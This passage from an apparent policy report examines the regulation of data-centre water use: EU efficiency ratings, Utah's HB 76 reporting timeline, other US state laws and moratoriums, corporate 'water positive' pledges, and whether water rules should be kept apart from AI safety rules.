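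On 21 September 2026, the Commission published a rating scheme that should make individual sites easier to compare. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the rules, and that the first labels should appear in 2027. The law firm Philip Lee says the draft rules place data centres in classes for energy and water efficiency. A weakness of efficiency classes is that a site that doubled both its computing and its water use would stay in the same class.

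The EU doesn't yet have minimum standards for water efficiency. Euronews' *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use* (2026) gave 2027 as the expected date for minimum performance rules, but that may be too soon. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) mentions only a plan to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it.

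### Utah's disclosure law, step by step

Utah is the second-driest American state. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (HB 76, 2026) applies to new data centres of at least 10,000 square feet that withdraw at least 75 acre-feet of water a year (about 24 million gallons, or 67,000 gallons a day). Its definition is based on servers, buildings and water, and doesn't mention AI.

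| When | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the city or county approves the land use | City or county | Notify the state's water-rights and water-quality divisions and the local water provider |
| 90 to 360 days before construction starts | Operator | Tell the water provider how much water the site will need, so that it can judge whether the location is suitable |
| Same period | Operator | Report the location, estimated annual withdrawal, and any plans for treating, cooling or reusing water to the Division of Water Rights |
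| By 1 July each year once the site is running | Operator | Report the previous year's actual withdrawals, and efforts to save water and prevent pollution, to the same division |
| By 1 September each year | Division of Water Rights | Publish each site's withdrawals |

Operators can ask the division to keep most of the other information confidential as a trade secret, but not the amount of water they withdraw. This makes Utah's law more useful to a site's neighbours than the EU's reporting scheme. However, water that a data centre used in January 2027 might not appear in the public figures until September 2028.

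The law also leaves out some sites that could cause problems. The Wisconsin data centre wouldn't have to report if it were in Utah, because its average use is well below the threshold, even though its peak use is enormous. The Water Report's *New Law Mandates Utah Data Center Water Reporting* explains that lawmakers limited the law to new facilities as a compromise with the industry. It isn't entirely clear which sites count as new. The statute covers data centres that begin operating on or after 1 July 2026, but the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting* says that sites already under construction by then are exempt.

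An operator that ignores a notice to submit a report faces a fine of up to $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, which is small compared with the cost of a data centre. HB 76 doesn't limit how much water a site can use. Its main effect is to give the water provider at least three months' warning before construction starts, which may not be long enough if the provider needs years to build more capacity.

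New Jersey's 2026 law comes closer to solving the problem of peak water use. Operators must report their peak daily use and their water sources to the state's Board of Public Utilities twice a year, according to News From The States, so officials there will know more than Utah's about water use on the hottest days. The board will summarise the data for the public, but the law limits what else people can obtain through public records requests. New Jersey residents may therefore know less about individual sites than Utah residents do.

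Earlier bills to make data centres report their water use often failed. Governors vetoed such bills in New Jersey and California, according to E&E News' *States push to end secrecy over data center water use*. California's governor rejected the water bill in 2025 but signed one on data centres' energy use, according to Hanson Bridgett's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed Data Center Law Relating to Water Supply*. By March 2026, Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* listed a new California bill that would make operators estimate their water use on the busiest day, under penalty of perjury.

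### Moratoriums

The Water Foundation counted moratorium bills in at least 11 states by early 2026. By July, 14 state legislatures had bills to restrict data centres, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it.

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state with a moratorium on new data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. It applies to those that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity, while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that the pause lasts one year. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that a bill with stricter rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul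 in early December.

New York's threshold is a poor guide to water use. A 49-megawatt data centre that consumed 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour would be exempt, although it would need about 560,000 gallons a day for cooling. A 60-megawatt site with closed-loop cooling would have to wait, even though it would take almost no water from the local supply. The threshold makes more sense for protecting the grid.

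Local pauses are much more common. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) noted that some places now act before any developer has applied. That gives officials time to write rules before they have a particular project to review.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres. The UK's Green Party has called for a British one, and some Labour MPs have signed a non-binding parliamentary motion supporting the idea. Both moratoriums were still proposals when Dumitriu wrote about them in October 2026. He thinks the Greens' campaign is mainly about water. The campaign began when 70% of England was in drought and thousands of households had lost their water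 supply.

Dumitriu argues that Britain should build more reservoirs instead of imposing a moratorium on new data centres. The UK government wants 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for AI by 2030, which he treats as 4 gigawatts more than it has now. If the new sites ran constantly and used 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, they would need 144 million litres a day, or 2.9% of the 5 billion litres a day that England could be short of by 2055. More than half of that shortfall comes from legal limits on the amount of water that companies can take from nature. These figures are good evidence that a moratorium wouldn't solve the national shortage, but they don't show whether a particular town could supply a new data centre before a new reservoir is finished.

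Brookings argues that moratoriums are no substitute for holding companies accountable, while the Water Foundation sees them as a way to gain time to put protections in place. These views are compatible, since a town is no better protected after a moratorium if it ends without new rules.

### What companies have promised

Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business have pledged to be "water positive" or something similar by 2030, which broadly means returning more water than their own operations consume. Google aims to replenish 120% of the fresh water that its offices and data centres consume, on average. The companies count projects such as repairing leaking pipes, restoring wetlands and helping farmers irrigate more efficiently towards these goals.

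These projects can do good, but a company could meet a worldwide target while harming one town. If it consumed 100 million gallons in a dry valley and restored 120 million in a wetter one, it would reach 120% without adding any water to the dry one. The pledges also generally leave out the water used to generate electricity, which was more than 95% of Meta's total in 2024.

Companies have also promised to use less water for cooling. In his Water Alternatives essay, Shah quotes Microsoft's chief executive as saying that a state-of-the-art data centre uses about as much water in a year as a restaurant. That is plausible for a closed-loop cooling system, but the comparison also leaves out the water used to generate electricity.

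A public pledge is harder to enforce than a contract. A town that wants a company to use recycled water or pay for a new pipe should put the promise in the supply agreement, with a penalty for breaking it.

### Should water rules stay separate from AI safety rules?

The case for separate rules is that water managers have the necessary powers and information. A utility knows how much water its pumps can deliver in August and can refuse requests for more. An AI company's safety team knows how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, but that skill doesn't help it measure an aquifer. A single framework for both jobs would assign each to some people who can't do it well.

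Water rules can also cover every user of the same source. If a bank and an AI company have data centres that draw on the same aquifer, a gallon taken by either does the same damage. A rule only for AI would miss the bank's water use, and officials would have to work out how much of the cooling at a site running both AI and other work was for AI. Utah avoids this problem because its rules apply regardless of what the servers do.

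The main objection to separate rules is that the people who decide whether to build AI don't see its total impact. For the 150-megawatt data centre with average American cooling, a planning board that looked only at on-site use would see about 7% of the water consumed. A different agency might regulate air pollution from the power station, and a third might approve the electricity price. Each could reasonably judge its part of the impact acceptable without anyone assessing the total.

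The EU's rules have a similar gap. The AI Office can obtain a model's energy consumption, and the data-centre database holds each site's water use. Neither set of rules requires anyone to record a particular model's water use, and nobody could calculate it from these figures without knowing where the model runs. Shah objects more broadly that looking at individual sites draws attention away from how society should use water and who benefits.

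Making companies pay for all the water, grid upgrades and pollution their data centres cause would answer part of the objection, because they would then add up those costs themselves before deciding to build. But companies don't pay for most of the harm from emissions, which Muller estimates at about ten times the cost of replacing the water. Most of the hidden cost is therefore pollution, which adding water to AI safety frameworks would not cover.

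Legislators also need the total when they decide whether to subsidise construction. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 11% of state data-centre bills in 2026 would create or increase incentives, down from about 32% in his earlier review. Before granting a tax break, a state could require a single statement of a project's water use, electricity demand, pollution and tax cost. The utility and the environmental agencies could supply the figures, and AI developers could keep testing their models under separate rules.
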